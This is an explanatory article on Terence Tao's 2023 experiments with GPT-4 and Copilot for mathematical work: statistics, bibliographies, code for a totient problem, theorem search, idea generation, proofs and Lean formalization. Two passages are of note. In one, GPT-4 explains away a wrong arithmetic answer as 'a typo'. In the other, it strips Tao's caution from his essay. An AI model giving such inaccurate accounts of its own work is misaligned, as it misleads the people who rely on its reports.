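# Terence Tao's 2023 assessments of GPT-4 as a tool for research mathematics

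## What did Tao test in 2023, and where did he report it?

Terence Tao is a mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006, and in 2023 he sat on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That year he tried GPT-4, an OpenAI program that answers questions in ordinary language, on whatever he was working on, including code, bibliographies, committee statistics, theorems he half remembered and an identity he wanted to prove. He reported the results piecemeal, mostly on social media, and also wrote a short essay that includes a prediction about what AI would do for mathematicians by 2026.

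### Language models and proof assistants

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A user gives it some text, the *prompt*, and the program repeatedly adds a likely next word until it has written a reply. In *Machine assisted proof*, a survey for mathematicians, Tao (2024) likens a model that has seen little text to the autocomplete on a smartphone. With enough varied text, the same procedure yields essays, working code and conversation. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Until then, OpenAI's chat website, ChatGPT, had run on a weaker model, GPT-3.5.

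Nothing in this procedure checks whether the words are true. LLMs often produce fluent text that is false or meaningless, which researchers call *hallucination*. Tao takes an example from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to compute 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. It answered 120, then worked through the calculation step by step and reached the correct answer, 92. When they asked about the discrepancy, it replied that the 120 was a typo. The first answer was probably wrong because the model produced it before writing any working, whereas the second could build on the steps already written.

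Several of Tao's experiments concern *semantic search*, which means finding a result from a description of what it says, without knowing its name or usual keywords. Mathematicians often need this because they can know roughly what a theorem ought to state without knowing which field it belongs to, and a keyword search is then not much help. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences already offered something similar for sequences, since anyone who can work out the first few terms of one can look up the literature on it. An LLM might do the same for theorems that a user can only describe in words.

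A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Tao took up Lean, one of the best known. The code compiles only if the argument is valid, so a hallucinated step produces an error message. Writing proofs this way takes a great deal of labor. For example, a mathematician can write a^b without saying what kind of numbers a and b are, but a proof assistant may require the author to specify this, because exponentiation has slightly different definitions for different kinds of number, which can differ on 0^0.

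Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called *formalization*, and Tao estimated in 2024 that it was about twenty times as hard as writing the ordinary proof. In a panel discussion that OpenAI (2023) posted in October, he said he had started learning one of these languages a few weeks earlier, and it had taken him about an hour to prove something on the level of 1 = 1. Before the end of the year, he led a group of about twenty people that formalized a 33-page proof in three weeks.

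Besides GPT-4, Tao used GitHub Copilot, an LLM-based autocomplete tool for code editors. He used it for Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians write papers in.

### The AI Anthology

Tao wrote the essay at the invitation of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In the fall of 2022 Horvitz was chairing Aether, a Microsoft committee to which OpenAI had given early access to GPT-4 so that it could look for risks. The model left him "awestruck", he writes in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (Horvitz, 2023). With OpenAI's support, he invited twenty experts to write about it, giving each of them early, confidential access and a set of case studies in education, science and medicine from his own explorations. He asked them to focus on how this technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society might best guide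 it for the greatest benefit to humanity. Tao is the only mathematician on the list of contributors that Microsoft (2023) published, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist Saul Perlmutter and the historian Ada Palmer.

Tao (2023) recalled on his blog that the invitation came in March. Microsoft says the contributors had access before GPT-4's public release, so he had it at most two weeks before the public did. His contribution, *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), is dated 12 June, when anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could already try the model.

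Microsoft, the publisher, had a stake in GPT-4's success because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building the model into its own products. Both questions also ask about benefits, and Horvitz writes that they highlight the importance of "maintaining an optimistic perspective". However, a note under the essay states that Tao took part voluntarily, that he received no incentives or compensation, and that the opinions are his own. He may still have been flattered to get early access. A better reason to trust the essay is that his posts outside the anthology contain much the same mixture of enthusiasm and complaint.

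### The sources

What Tao found is spread over five places:

- March to September 2023: posts on Mathstodon, a social media server for mathematicians. They include Tao's post of 9 April 2023 on gathering conference statistics and Tao's post of 1 September on code for a problem in number theory.
- 12 June 2023: the anthology essay.
- 19 and 20 June 2023: Tao's answers to readers in the comments on his blog.
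- 9 October 2023: the OpenAI panel, where he spoke alongside three of the company's researchers, Ilya Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki and Daniel Selsam.
- 8 June 2024: the survey *Machine assisted proof*, which summarizes the GPT-4 and Copilot experiments in about a page.

The Mathstodon posts are the most useful of these sources because Tao wrote them close to the event, sometimes shared his prompts, and answered readers' questions about how he had checked the output. The survey, written a year later, is less exact about which model he used. It describes the experiments as tests of GPT-4, but he wrote some of the posts before GPT-4 was released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *陶哲轩:用ChatGPT写代码太省时间了* (2023) that Tao's early test of semantic search used ChatGPT, a name that covers more than one model.

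All of this is one expert's account of his own trials. Tao did not use a fixed set of problems or keep score, so his account shows what kind of help he got and how things went wrong, but not how often GPT-4 made errors.

### A function and a probability kernel

On 5 March 2023, nine days before GPT-4's release, Tao posted a comparison of ordinary software and AI tools in general. The comparison is a good guide to his later experiments.

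In this comparison, ordinary software behaves like a mathematical function f: X → Y, where X is the set of inputs the program can handle and Y is the set of possible outputs. Each x in X always produces the same output f(x), and an input outside X produces nothing or nonsense. Tao's example is the LaTeX compiler, which turns LaTeX code into a PDF. If the code is correct and the right packages are available, the compiler returns a perfect PDF every time. A misplaced brace may produce error messages or a horribly mangled page. The user usually sees at once that something has gone wrong, even if the brace takes a while to find.

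An AI tool is more like a probability kernel, μ: X → Pr(Y), where Pr(Y) is the set of probability distributions on Y. Given an input x, the tool draws its output at random from a distribution μₓ. An ordinary function is the special case in which μₓ puts all its probability on the one point f(x). Tao described μₓ as somewhat concentrated around the perfect result f(x), so a typical output is roughly right, with a random error that may be noticeable only on close inspection. However, the tool handles noisy or badly formatted input much better.

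Presumably, an AI version of the LaTeX compiler could get past a misplaced brace but could also drop a minus sign from a file with no errors. Tao thought such a compiler would be useful, though people would have to work with it interactively rather than "click once and forget."

One reader objected that "somewhat concentrated around the perfect result" was a huge assumption. The phrase assumes both that the average output resembles the right answer and that "close" means close in meaning, although an LLM learns from the statistics of words. Two proofs that differ by a single "not" have nearly identical wording but contradict each other, and the reader pointed out that LLMs were notoriously bad at negation. The reader also raised ill-conditioning, the term in numerical analysis for a problem where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. If such problems are common,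 they also count against the claim that these tools handle messy input well.

The objection seems right for research mathematics and less so for routine work. At the October panel, Tao said that GPT's answers to questions in a mathematician's own specialty were sometimes correct, sometimes almost correct and sometimes nonsense, and nonsense is hard to describe as a small deviation from f(x). But he reported in the survey that with basic code and messy bibliographies, the first attempt was often satisfactory or nearly so, which is what a distribution centered near the right answer would give. For some requests, such as those for ideas about an unsolved problem, f(x) doesn't exist because there is no single perfect reply.

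Other readers questioned the contrast between the two kinds of software. The mathematician John Baez noted that the randomness need not be real, since a complicated enough deterministic function may be easiest to model as a probability kernel. The computer scientist Martín Escardó observed that floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to approximate real numbers, has a similar defect, because nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is correct. Another reader replied that people can prove bounds on the error in floating-point programs, and have done so for many widely used packages, but doubted that anyone could do the same for machine learning. Proof assistants offer a partial solution for mathematics. They can reject a faulty proof after an LLM has written it, though they put no bound on how often the LLM makes mistakes.

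### Four expectations about software

The anthology essay starts from a similar contrast, without the mathematics. Tao lists four things people have come to expect of information technology. First, it improves quickly early on, at roughly the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years), and then settles into small upgrades. Second, each tool gives reliable, high-quality output, but only for clean input in exactly the format it needs. Third, more advanced tools have more complicated specifications, which makes them harder to connect, especially across companies, unless good standards exist. Fourth, humans make all the key decisions, and software affects those decisions only by succeeding or failing at the tasks they give it.

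Tao thought generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would force people to recalibrate or drop all four expectations. He based most of his argument on the tolerance for messy input. At first he made his prompts as precise as he could, a habit from programming, but he got the best results when he gave that up and "simply threw lots of raw text at the AI".

Tao concluded from this that programs would have less need for a common format if they could interpret any output from one another, and that AI tools might then work with traditional software, with each other and with a user's personal data. In 2023 this was still mostly a hope. When GPT-4 compiled the conference statistics for him in April, he was still cutting and pasting between web pages, the chat window and a spreadsheet, which he called the only tedious part of the job. A year later he wrote that the links between GPT-4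 and outside tools such as Wolfram Alpha, a calculation engine, were not yet seamless.

Tao argued that the AI of 2023 could already offer a working mathematician hints and promising leads, and so take an active part in deciding what to try. He was less enthusiastic in blog comments a week later. He had asked GPT-4 to act as a collaborator on a test problem, and called the results "only mildly promising".

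Tao does not argue separately about the pace of improvement. The closest he comes is forecasting that "2026-level AI", used properly and combined with other tools, would be a trustworthy co-author. In the essay, he is blunt that people would be giving up some reliability. LLM answers in mathematics often turned out to be nonsense on close inspection, and the stylistic signs he normally used to "smell out" a hopeless argument were of little use because the nonsense read like competent work. Such errors are harder to spot than those in LaTeX, where the user can generally see that the page is mangled.

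Tao also put the anthology's questions to GPT-4 and published the results on his blog as *GPT-4 generated article* (2023). GPT-4's essay recommended ethical development, education and public-private partnerships. Tao then gave GPT-4 a draft of his own essay and asked it to rewrite its essay in his style and to make his more effective. He found the results reasonably well written and on topic, but not exceptional in content. GPT-4's revision of Tao's essay reads smoothly and follows the order of his argument, but omits his list of four expectations and the year in his forecast.

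## What work did GPT-4 save him?

On 9 April 2023 Tao reported that GPT-4 had, for the first time, definitely saved him a significant amount of tedious work. He was chairing the Structure Committee of the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main conference, and needed statistics on the previous congress, such as the number of speakers in each section, allowing for speakers who belonged to more than one. The data on about 200 speakers were in tables on web pages and in PDFs. Tao (2023) wrote that in the past he would have typed all of it into a spreadsheet and then worked out which functions he needed. GPT-4 handled both tasks in a few minutes, and he found the process somewhat enjoyable.

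### Clerical work

A reader asked whether Tao was sure of the results, and suggested three reasons he might be: he had spot-checked them, he had used GPT enough to trust it, or a few small errors wouldn't matter. "Yes, yes, and yes," Tao replied, adding that there were some obvious checksums, such as computing the total number of speakers in several different ways. Comparing totals shows whether GPT-4 has dropped a speaker or counted one twice, but not whether it has put one in the wrong section, which leaves the total unchanged, so he needed the spot checks too.

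Another reader had tried almost the same thing with GPT-3.5, and it made so many errors that it wasn't worth the time. Neither of them counted errors and their data differed, so this is weak evidence about the two models. But it suggests that Tao might have given up on the job if he had tried it a few months earlier.

Tao also used GPT-4 to format bibliographies. He would paste in references scraped from the internet, along with a few examples of the format he wanted, and ask for a LaTeX bibliography. The examples saved him from writing out the formatting rules, as he would have had to for an ordinary program. Entries in the wrong format are easy to spot, but a page number that changed in the copying would be harder to notice.

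He could also give GPT-4 the first few pages of a recent preprint and get back half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on it. In the anthology essay, Tao said he planned to use prompts like this to prepare his own talks and to start reading technically complex papers. A bad question did little harm, since he could ignore it.

These jobs suit the loose prompting that he recommends in the essay. A conventional script for the congress data would need separate instructions for each table layout. Tao had also begun to ask GPT-4 casual, vague questions where he would previously have prepared a careful search query. However, he doesn't compare a careful prompt with a loose one, so the advice rests on his impression. His own request for code in September was only partly loose, since he was relaxed about the programming language and the method but defined the mathematical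 problem exactly.

GPT-4's writing was less useful to him. Tao mentions asking it for first drafts of complex documents but doesn't say how much of them he kept. The published example is GPT-4's anthology essay, which he resolved not to look at too carefully before writing his own. The texts in *GPT-4 generated article* support his view that the content was unexceptional. GPT-4's essay opens in the voice of a mathematician who has devoted his life to "intricate patterns and structures" but gives no example from mathematics. GPT-4 also removed some of Tao's caution when it edited his essay. Tao had written that tolerance for messy input "may enable" AI tools to integrate with traditional software, and in GPT-4's version it "enables" them to do so "seamlessly".

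### A program for M(n)

On 1 September 2023 Tao asked GPT-4 for code to help with a problem about Euler's totient function. The totient φ(n) is the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that have no common factor with n other than 1. For example, φ(6) = 2, because only 1 and 5 qualify. The totient grows in the long run but often drops along the way. M(n) is the length of the longest subsequence of 1, 2, ..., n on which the totient never drops.

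| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(n) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| M(n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer from the generated code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The totient never drops up to n = 5, so one can keep every number. At n = 6 it falls from 4 to 2, which rules out keeping all six. Leaving out either 5 or 6 removes the drop, so M(6) = 5.

If p is prime, then φ(p) = p − 1, so the totient increases along the primes, and M(n) is at least the number of primes up to n. In *Sets of monotonicity for Euler's totient function*, Pollack, Pomerance and Treviño conjectured that from n = 31,957 onward M(n) is exactly the number of primes plus 64. Later in September, in *Monotone nondecreasing sequences of the Euler totient function*, Tao (2023) proved that the ratio of M(n) to the number of primes tends to 1, answering a question of Paul Erdős. The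 proof doesn't depend on computed values of M, so the code was useful only for exploring the problem.

GPT-4 very probably wrote this code, although Tao calls the model only "GPT" in his post, and the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (2023) (机器之心), which reprinted the prompt and the code, calls it "ChatGPT". The best evidence is the 2024 survey, where Tao links to a collection of his posts as "my own experiments with GPT-4" and lists Python code among the most productive uses. The survey is sometimes imprecise about versions, but GPT-4 had been out for more than five months when Tao wrote the post.

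Tao asked for a program in a standard language such as Python or C++. He defined M(n), gave the example of n = 6 and said he would ideally like the program to be reasonably quick for n up to about 100. He suggested dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, but said brute force might be good enough to begin with.

GPT-4's Python had two main parts. One computed the totient, with a routine so clever that Tao had to stare at it for a few minutes to see why it worked. The routine relies on the fact that φ(n) equals n multiplied by (1 − 1/p) for each prime p that divides n. It starts with a result of n and tries the possible divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to the square root of n. When it finds a divisor p, it divides n by p as many times as it can, then reduces the result by 1/p of its value. It never has to test whether a divisor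 is prime, because by the time it reaches 4, for example, it has already removed every factor of 2. If what remains of n at the end is larger than 1, it is a prime, and the routine reduces the result once more in the same way. For n = 6, the divisor 2 reduces the result from 6 to 3. Dividing 6 by 2 leaves the prime 3, which reduces the result from 3 to 2.

The other part, which was supposed to find the longest subsequence, was wrong. It checked only runs of consecutive integers for a drop in the totient, but a subsequence may skip numbers. The prompt had made this clear, since one of Tao's two examples for n = 6 was {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, which skips 5.

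GPT-4 had included one test in the program, for n = 6, with a comment giving the expected output as 5. The faulty code passes it because the run from 1 to 5 is one of the longest valid subsequences. The error first matters at n = 7, where the code returns 5 but the right answer is 6. The totient drops between 5 and 6, so the longest run without a drop is 1 to 5. Skipping 6 leaves {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, with totients 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, and the drop rules out keeping all seven numbers.

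At n = 10,000, the code would still return 5, but the right answer is 1,276. This is because the only run of five consecutive numbers below 2 billion without a drop is the one that starts at 1, according to entry *A295865* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

### Repairing and checking the code

Tao wrote the program he wanted by hand, with GPT-4's code as a starting point. *Length of the longest subsequence of 1,...,n on which the Euler totient* (Tao, 2023), which he submitted to the same encyclopedia that day, gives values of M and an unsigned Python program, presumably his. The program keeps GPT-4's totient routine almost unchanged and replaces the search with dynamic programming. For each number k, it stores the length of the longest valid subsequence so far whose last totient is at most k. For each new number n, it looks up the length stored for φ(n), adds one, and updates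 any stored lengths that are now too small.

After n = 5, for example, the stored length is 4 for k = 2 and 5 for k = 4 or more. The number 6 has totient 2, so it can extend a subsequence of length 4 to length 5, which only ties the longest so far. The number 7 has totient 6, so it can extend any of the subsequences of length 5, which gives M(7) = 6.

The repair also had a bug. Tao said he had initialized a two-dimensional array incorrectly because of Python's distinction between passing data by reference and by value, which trips him up almost every time. He had probably made the common mistake of filling a table with the same row repeatedly, so that a change to one row changes them all. He found the bug by inspecting the program's updates as it ran.

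The computer scientist Talia Ringer asked Tao how he had checked the patched code, since bugs in AI-generated code can be subtle. For n = 6, Tao had printed each update and compared it with the steps he got by running the algorithm by hand. For n up to 10, he compared the output with values of M that he had calculated by hand, and for n = 10,000, with the value of 1,276 in the paper by Pollack and colleagues. The last check is by far the strongest, because a program with a mistake in its method would be very unlikely to produce exactly that number.

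By the end he had the first 10,000 values of M, and thought GPT-4 had probably saved him about half an hour.

### Why nearly correct code was worth having

Ringer was surprised that patching the code had been quicker than writing it from scratch, and usually finds the opposite. Another reader had asked GPT for a program to do Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations, and said that debugging the incorrect program was harder than writing one would have been.

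The difference probably comes from what each person already knew. Tao didn't use Python regularly and couldn't remember basic syntax, such as how to write a for loop. He said that without a draft he would have had to google almost every line. GPT-4 supplied the syntax, and its mistake was in the mathematics, which he understood well enough to see what the search had left out. He could also test the repaired program against known answers. A fluent programmer gains little from correct syntax and still has to find the bugs. Tao agreed with Ringer about proofs, where he was the expert and would rather start from scratch.

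Half an hour is also a small saving, since Tao said he needed a calculation like this about once a month. He didn't time the alternative, and there was a better one. A co-author of the earlier paper later told him that Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, could compute M(10,000) in one short line with a built-in function for the longest ordered sequence. Tao then asked GPT for a Mathematica version, which worked but was longer.

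He did expect to use GPT again for similar calculations, and it later saved him more work. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says ChatGPT saved him hours solving a math problem* describes a case where ChatGPT wrote Python code, spotted errors and helped choose parameters. By March 2026 he was regularly using ChatGPT for code and images in his research, according to OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026), a page on OpenAI's own website.

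### Copilot and a hundred hours of Lean

A reader who replied about the M(n) code recommended GitHub Copilot. Tao doubted that he wrote enough code to need it, but he wrote LaTeX every day and agreed to try the editor the reader used. That autumn he used Copilot heavily while formalizing one of his own papers in Lean. Copilot is a separate product from GPT-4, and Tao calls it "another GPT model" without giving a version, so its successes are weak evidence about GPT-4.

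The paper concerned symmetric means. The kth symmetric mean of n real numbers is the average of all products of k of them, and the paper bounds later means in terms of two consecutive earlier ones. In a post of 27 October 2023, Tao (2023) said that formalizing each line of proof in one section had taken about an hour. When he finished in early November, he put the total at perhaps a hundred hours over a month, about 20 times as long as writing the paper in LaTeX.

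His own inexperience slowed him at first, and later the limits of Lean's tools and the speed of its compiler did. The length of the code doesn't explain the delay, since the main Lean files were about three times the size of the LaTeX source (a bit over 110 kilobytes against 37) but the work took twenty times as long.

Tao said GPT greatly sped up his learning of Lean's syntax in the early stages, as it had with Python. He found lemmas he needed with Lean's own search commands and a search engine called Moogle. Copilot completed one or more lines at a time, often with an ability he called "uncanny." He still had to ask human experts on a Lean forum for many tips, and several of them wrote improved tools for him during the project.

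He had all this help during the hundred hours, so the factor of 20 is the slowdown with AI assistance. He didn't formalize anything comparable without Copilot, so there is no way to tell how much time it saved. In the 2024 survey Tao described a "small but noticeable speedup" in both LaTeX and Lean, though the quality of the suggestions varied greatly. In his best example, from a LaTeX note on estimating integrals, he had split an integral into three parts and written out the estimate for the first. Copilot then suggested the estimate for the second, with the variables changed correctly throughout.

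Tao learned to exploit this kind of repetition. On 19 November, during the group project that followed, Tao (2023) reported that if he wrote one line of Lean and then described a similar line in a comment, in ordinary mathematical English, Copilot would often adapt the first line correctly. For example, once he had defined a quantity I₁ and stated an estimate for it, Copilot could produce the definition and estimate for a similar quantity, I₂.

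## Could GPT-4 find theorems, suggest ideas or write proofs?

For most of the tasks GPT-4 did well, Tao knew beforehand what a good result would look like. He also asked it for theorems, ideas and proofs, which were closer to research. The answers were often wrong, and their value depended on how much of them he could use.

### A search for Cramér's theorem

Tao's best-documented test of semantic search concerned the tail probability of a sum of independent random variables, which is the chance that the sum lands far from its average. He asked how to find the exponential rate at which this probability shrinks. The answer is Cramér's theorem, a basic result in large deviation theory. Tao explains in the 2024 survey that he left out keywords such as "large deviation theory" to see whether the model could find the theorem from the description alone.

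Suppose that X₁, X₂, ... are independent random variables with the same distribution, and let Sₙ be the sum of the first n. The *logarithmic moment generating function* of the distribution is

Λ(t) = log E[exp(tX)],

where X is any one of the variables and E denotes the average value. Assume that Λ(t) is finite for every t. The *rate function* I(a) is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of ta − Λ(t) over all real numbers t. Cramér's theorem states that for any a above the average of X,

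(1/n) log P(Sₙ ≥ na) → −I(a) as n → ∞.

In other words, the probability that the sum reaches na is roughly exp(−nI(a)) when n is large.

Half of the proof is short and shows where Λ comes from. For any t > 0, Sₙ is at least na exactly when exp(tSₙ) is at least exp(nta). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a level c is at most its average divided by c. The average of exp(tSₙ) is exp(nΛ(t)), because the variables are independent and each contributes the same factor. So P(Sₙ ≥ na) is at most exp(−n(ta − Λ(t))), and the best choice of t gives the bound exp(−nI(a)). The harder half shows that the probability doesn't shrink at a faster exponential rate.

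For example, if a fair coin is tossed 100 times, with each head counted as 1 and each tail as 0, then Λ(t) = log((1 + eᵗ)/2). For 75 or more heads, a = 0.75, and ta − Λ(t) is largest when eᵗ = 3. This gives I(0.75) = 0.75 log 3 − log 2, or about 0.131, so the estimated probability is exp(−13.1), about 2 in a million. The exact probability is about 0.28 in a million. The estimate is about seven times too high because the theorem gives only the exponential rate and leaves out factors that change more slowly with n.

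The model didn't name the theorem, and its explanation was nonsense, but it did mention the logarithmic moment generating function. Anyone who looked up that phrase would probably soon find Cramér's theorem, so the reply was useful as a search result. Jiqizhixin, apparently describing the same test, reported that Tao was not very satisfied with the results but thought such models could do part of the work of semantic search by generating hints.

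Tao probably ran this test on ChatGPT when it still used GPT-3.5, although the survey calls the model GPT-4. The ID of his original Mathstodon post dates it to 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4's release. His invitation to try an early version of GPT-4 also came in March, so he would have had to get access and run the test on the first day of the month. The failure is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4.

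### Asking for ideas

Tao had more luck when he asked for suggestions on proving a combinatorial identity, a formula that often equates two ways of counting the same thing. In the panel discussion that OpenAI (2023) posted in October, he recalled telling the model to pretend to be a colleague he was asking for advice. According to the survey, GPT-4 listed several methods he had already considered (asymptotic analysis, induction and numerical experiments) and some generic advice, such as simplifying the expressions and looking for similar problems. It also suggested generating functions, which he had overlooked and which solved the problem fairly readily.

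A generating function packs a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, ... into one expression, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + ..., so that algebra on the expression proves facts about the sequence. A textbook identity, not the one Tao was working on, illustrates the method. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. Then

C(n, 0)² + C(n, 1)² + ... + C(n, n)² = C(2n, n).

For n = 2, the identity is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The generating function of C(n, 0), C(n, 1), ... is (1 + x)ⁿ, because expanding the product gives xᵏ once for each way of choosing k of the n brackets. When (1 + x)ⁿ is multiplied by itself, each xⁿ term comes from xᵏ in one factor and xⁿ⁻ᵏ in the other, for some k from 0 to n. The coefficient of xⁿ is therefore the sum of C(n, k) × C(n, n − k), which is the left side of the identity because C(n, n − k) = C(n, k). But the product is also (1 + x)²ⁿ, where the coefficient of xⁿ is C(2n, n), so the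 two sides are equal.

This is a standard technique, and Tao told the panel that it was an obvious choice in retrospect. He said people can get stuck by reaching for the first tool that comes to mind, and he used the model as a sanity check. GPT-4 had reminded an expert of something he knew, which is easier than finding a new method but still useful.

He also told the panel that, out of perhaps eight suggestions in such a list, four or five were obvious things he knew wouldn't work, two were rubbish, and one or two were things he hadn't thought of. That rate is tolerable for an expert who can dismiss the bad ones quickly. Even a wrong answer sometimes helped, because seeing why it was wrong made him think of the right approach. Tao compared this to Cunningham's law, the joke that the way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one and wait for corrections.

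Two of the OpenAI researchers on the panel were less enthusiastic. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the training of GPT-4, said he had not had much success using it to generate ideas, and Daniel Selsam said he didn't use it much for that or for hard research problems. Tao found it useful only at the very start of a problem. Once he began to see how to proceed, he thought too few of its suggestions were worth reading and it was best to just do the work.

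In a blog comment of 19 June 2023, Tao describes a similar experiment. He told GPT-4 to act as a collaborator on a test problem by suggesting techniques and directions, but not to attempt a solution, because he thought LLMs were still "quite terrible" at solving such problems directly. He called this test "only mildly promising". He found GPT-4 an enthusiastic sounding board, but he already knew most of the useful references and ideas it offered, and others were less relevant. A few times it had suggested a concept that was relevant in a way he found non-obvious, though it couldn't explain coherently why.

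Tao was less consistent about who else would benefit. In the June comment he said he could see this style of prompting being useful to a more junior researcher, or to himself in an area further from his own. At the panel he said these tools could raise a complete novice to the level of an advanced beginner. But in the survey he wrote that the list of ideas for the identity would probably have been of little use to a novice, who wouldn't have known which to pursue.

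These views are compatible if GPT-4 helps most when the user knows enough to judge a suggestion but not enough to have thought of it already. A junior researcher may be in that position, as Tao was with code. An expert has already thought of most of its suggestions, and a novice might spend a week on a bad one. This is a guess about other people, though, because all the trials were Tao's own.

### Why the proofs were hard to use

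GPT-4 could sometimes write a correct proof. In the survey, Tao cites a case from Bubeck and colleagues in which it gave a complete and correct proof of a problem that was not in its training data, taken from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He contrasts this with their arithmetic example, in which the model at first got 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong. A student who could write the Olympiad proof would rarely get that sum wrong, but GPT-4 could solve a hard problem and still make mistakes in easy steps.

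Olympiad problems are also quite different from research problems. As Tao told the panel that OpenAI hosted, contestants know that a solution exists and that standard techniques will be enough to find it. Nobody expects them to invent deep new mathematics.

GPT-4 was particularly weak at long arguments. Tao compared working through a complex problem with GPT to guiding an undergraduate during office hours. If he broke the problem into steps and corrected each one, they could reach the end, but if he let the student continue uncorrected, the mistakes compounded. If each step of a proof had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step proof would be entirely right only about 36% of the time.

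These errors were also unusually hard to spot. Mathematicians can often dismiss a doubtful argument from the way it is written, without reading every line. Someone who misuses standard terms or skips the known difficulty in a problem has probably made a serious mistake somewhere. This works because people generally learn to write like mathematicians while they are learning mathematics. An LLM can learn the style from text without learning to reason equally well, so good style is no longer much evidence of a good argument. Tao concludes in the anthology essay that only line-by-line reading can show whether an argument has any substance.

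Much of the benefit is lost because a mathematician who has to read every line, find the error and repair it may spend longer than it would take to write a proof. This is why Tao preferred to start from scratch with proofs in his own field, although he had been glad to repair the faulty code for M(n). He could also run the code and compare its output with known values, but an ordinary written proof can't be tested this way.

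Tao is somewhat more hopeful in the essay. He writes that even nonsensical proofs from LLMs often refer to relevant concepts, and that experts can, with effort, turn ideas that don't work as presented into a correct and original argument. This doesn't really conflict with his later remark. It may be sensible to keep the concept and discard the proof, much as with the reply about Cramér's theorem.

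When a mathematician in the audience asked Tao whether he had given GPT-4 drafts of his own lemmas to check for mistakes, he said he hadn't really tried, apart from some very small statements, because he didn't think checking for correctness was a strength of language models. He had used ChatPDF, a tool that answers questions about an uploaded document, to get the main theorems and ideas of a paper, but found it not completely accurate. He wanted people to get better at checking instead, and suggested that teachers give students a question along with GPT's wrong answer and ask them to criticize and fix the answer.

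### Kevin Buzzard's doubts

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, saw the same failures and drew a harsher conclusion. In *Bangalore talk on LLM+ITP*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard (2023) wrote on 11 April that he was "utterly baffled" by the fuss about systems that anyone could so easily get to talk nonsense. (An ITP, or interactive theorem prover, is a proof assistant.) He had just given a talk on whether computers would take his job. He pointed to a proof from ChatGPT that there are infinitely many even numbers ending in 7, although every number ending in 7 is odd.

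He also described a subtler failure, in which a model learns the proof that there are infinitely many primes and adapts it into a false but plausible proof that infinitely many primes end in 7. The statement is true, but the simple proof doesn't carry over. Euclid's proof multiplies some known primes together and adds 1. The result must have a prime factor that isn't among them, but that factor need not end in 7. For example, 7 × 17 + 1 = 120, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Dirichlet's 19th-century proof of the statement about primes ending in 7 needs much more theory.

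Buzzard argued that small changes to a problem can completely change its nature. Mathematicians found all the rational solutions of x⁴ + y⁴ = 16 in the 1700s, but didn't find those of x⁴ + y⁴ = 17 until the late 1990s, after developing a great deal of new theory. A program that reasons by analogy would treat the two equations as nearly identical. He thought mathematics required profound conceptual understanding, and worried that AI enthusiasts didn't realize how difficult it was.

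Siddhartha Gadgil replied that models should be judged by whether one could, with some work, get useful answers out of them, rather than by the nonsense they produced. Jason Rute agreed that the models were "mostly crap on mathematics" but thought that even a system at the level of an undergraduate on a summer research program would have many uses. Buzzard acknowledged that he had made only three queries, all to ChatGPT, and asked others to tell him if he was being unfair.

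Tao and Buzzard largely agreed about the quality of the proofs but disagreed about whether a tool that produced them was worth using. Buzzard's examples are a good argument against trusting an analogy as a proof, but a weaker one against asking for an analogy as a hint, since a wrong suggestion to try generating functions does little harm. Tao had also used the models far more, so he is better placed to judge whether they were ever useful. But his main success was with a standard technique, while Buzzard was asking about problems that had needed new ideas.

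### The same question in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Tao repeated some of his earlier tests on a prototype. According to the technology outlet The Stack, he found that it was more capable than previous versions but still struggled with the most advanced research tasks.

On the Cramér question, o1 identified the theorem and gave what Tao called a perfectly satisfactory answer. He had discussed the question on Mathstodon before without fully revealing the answer, so o1 probably hadn't just memorized it. He was more cautious about o1's perfect answer to a question from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, because o1 might have seen the original page in training.

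On a challenging complex analysis problem about power series with bounded coefficients, o1 did less well. With a lot of hints and prodding, it could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it didn't come up with the key ideas on its own and made some non-trivial mistakes. Tao wrote that the experience was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and that earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. The comparison wasn't controlled, because he had used the same problem with GPT-4 but had asked it to help write up a proof rather than find one.

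He also asked o1 to start formalizing in Lean a proof that one form of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, follows from another. Its task was to split the proof into smaller lemmas and state them formally, without proving them. It split the problem up sensibly, but its code contained several mistakes, partly because its training data lacked up-to-date information on Lean and its library.

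The graduate student remark spread widely, and Tao soon apologized for it. He said he had given the impression that one could rank students by a fixed, one-dimensional level of competence. He wrote that helping with someone else's research project is a relatively minor part of a student's life, and that students who are weak at first can become quite proficient within a few years. He still thought it reasonable to rate AI models this way because an individual model doesn't have the same capacity for long-term growth. He changed the comparison to a "static simulation" of a graduate student.

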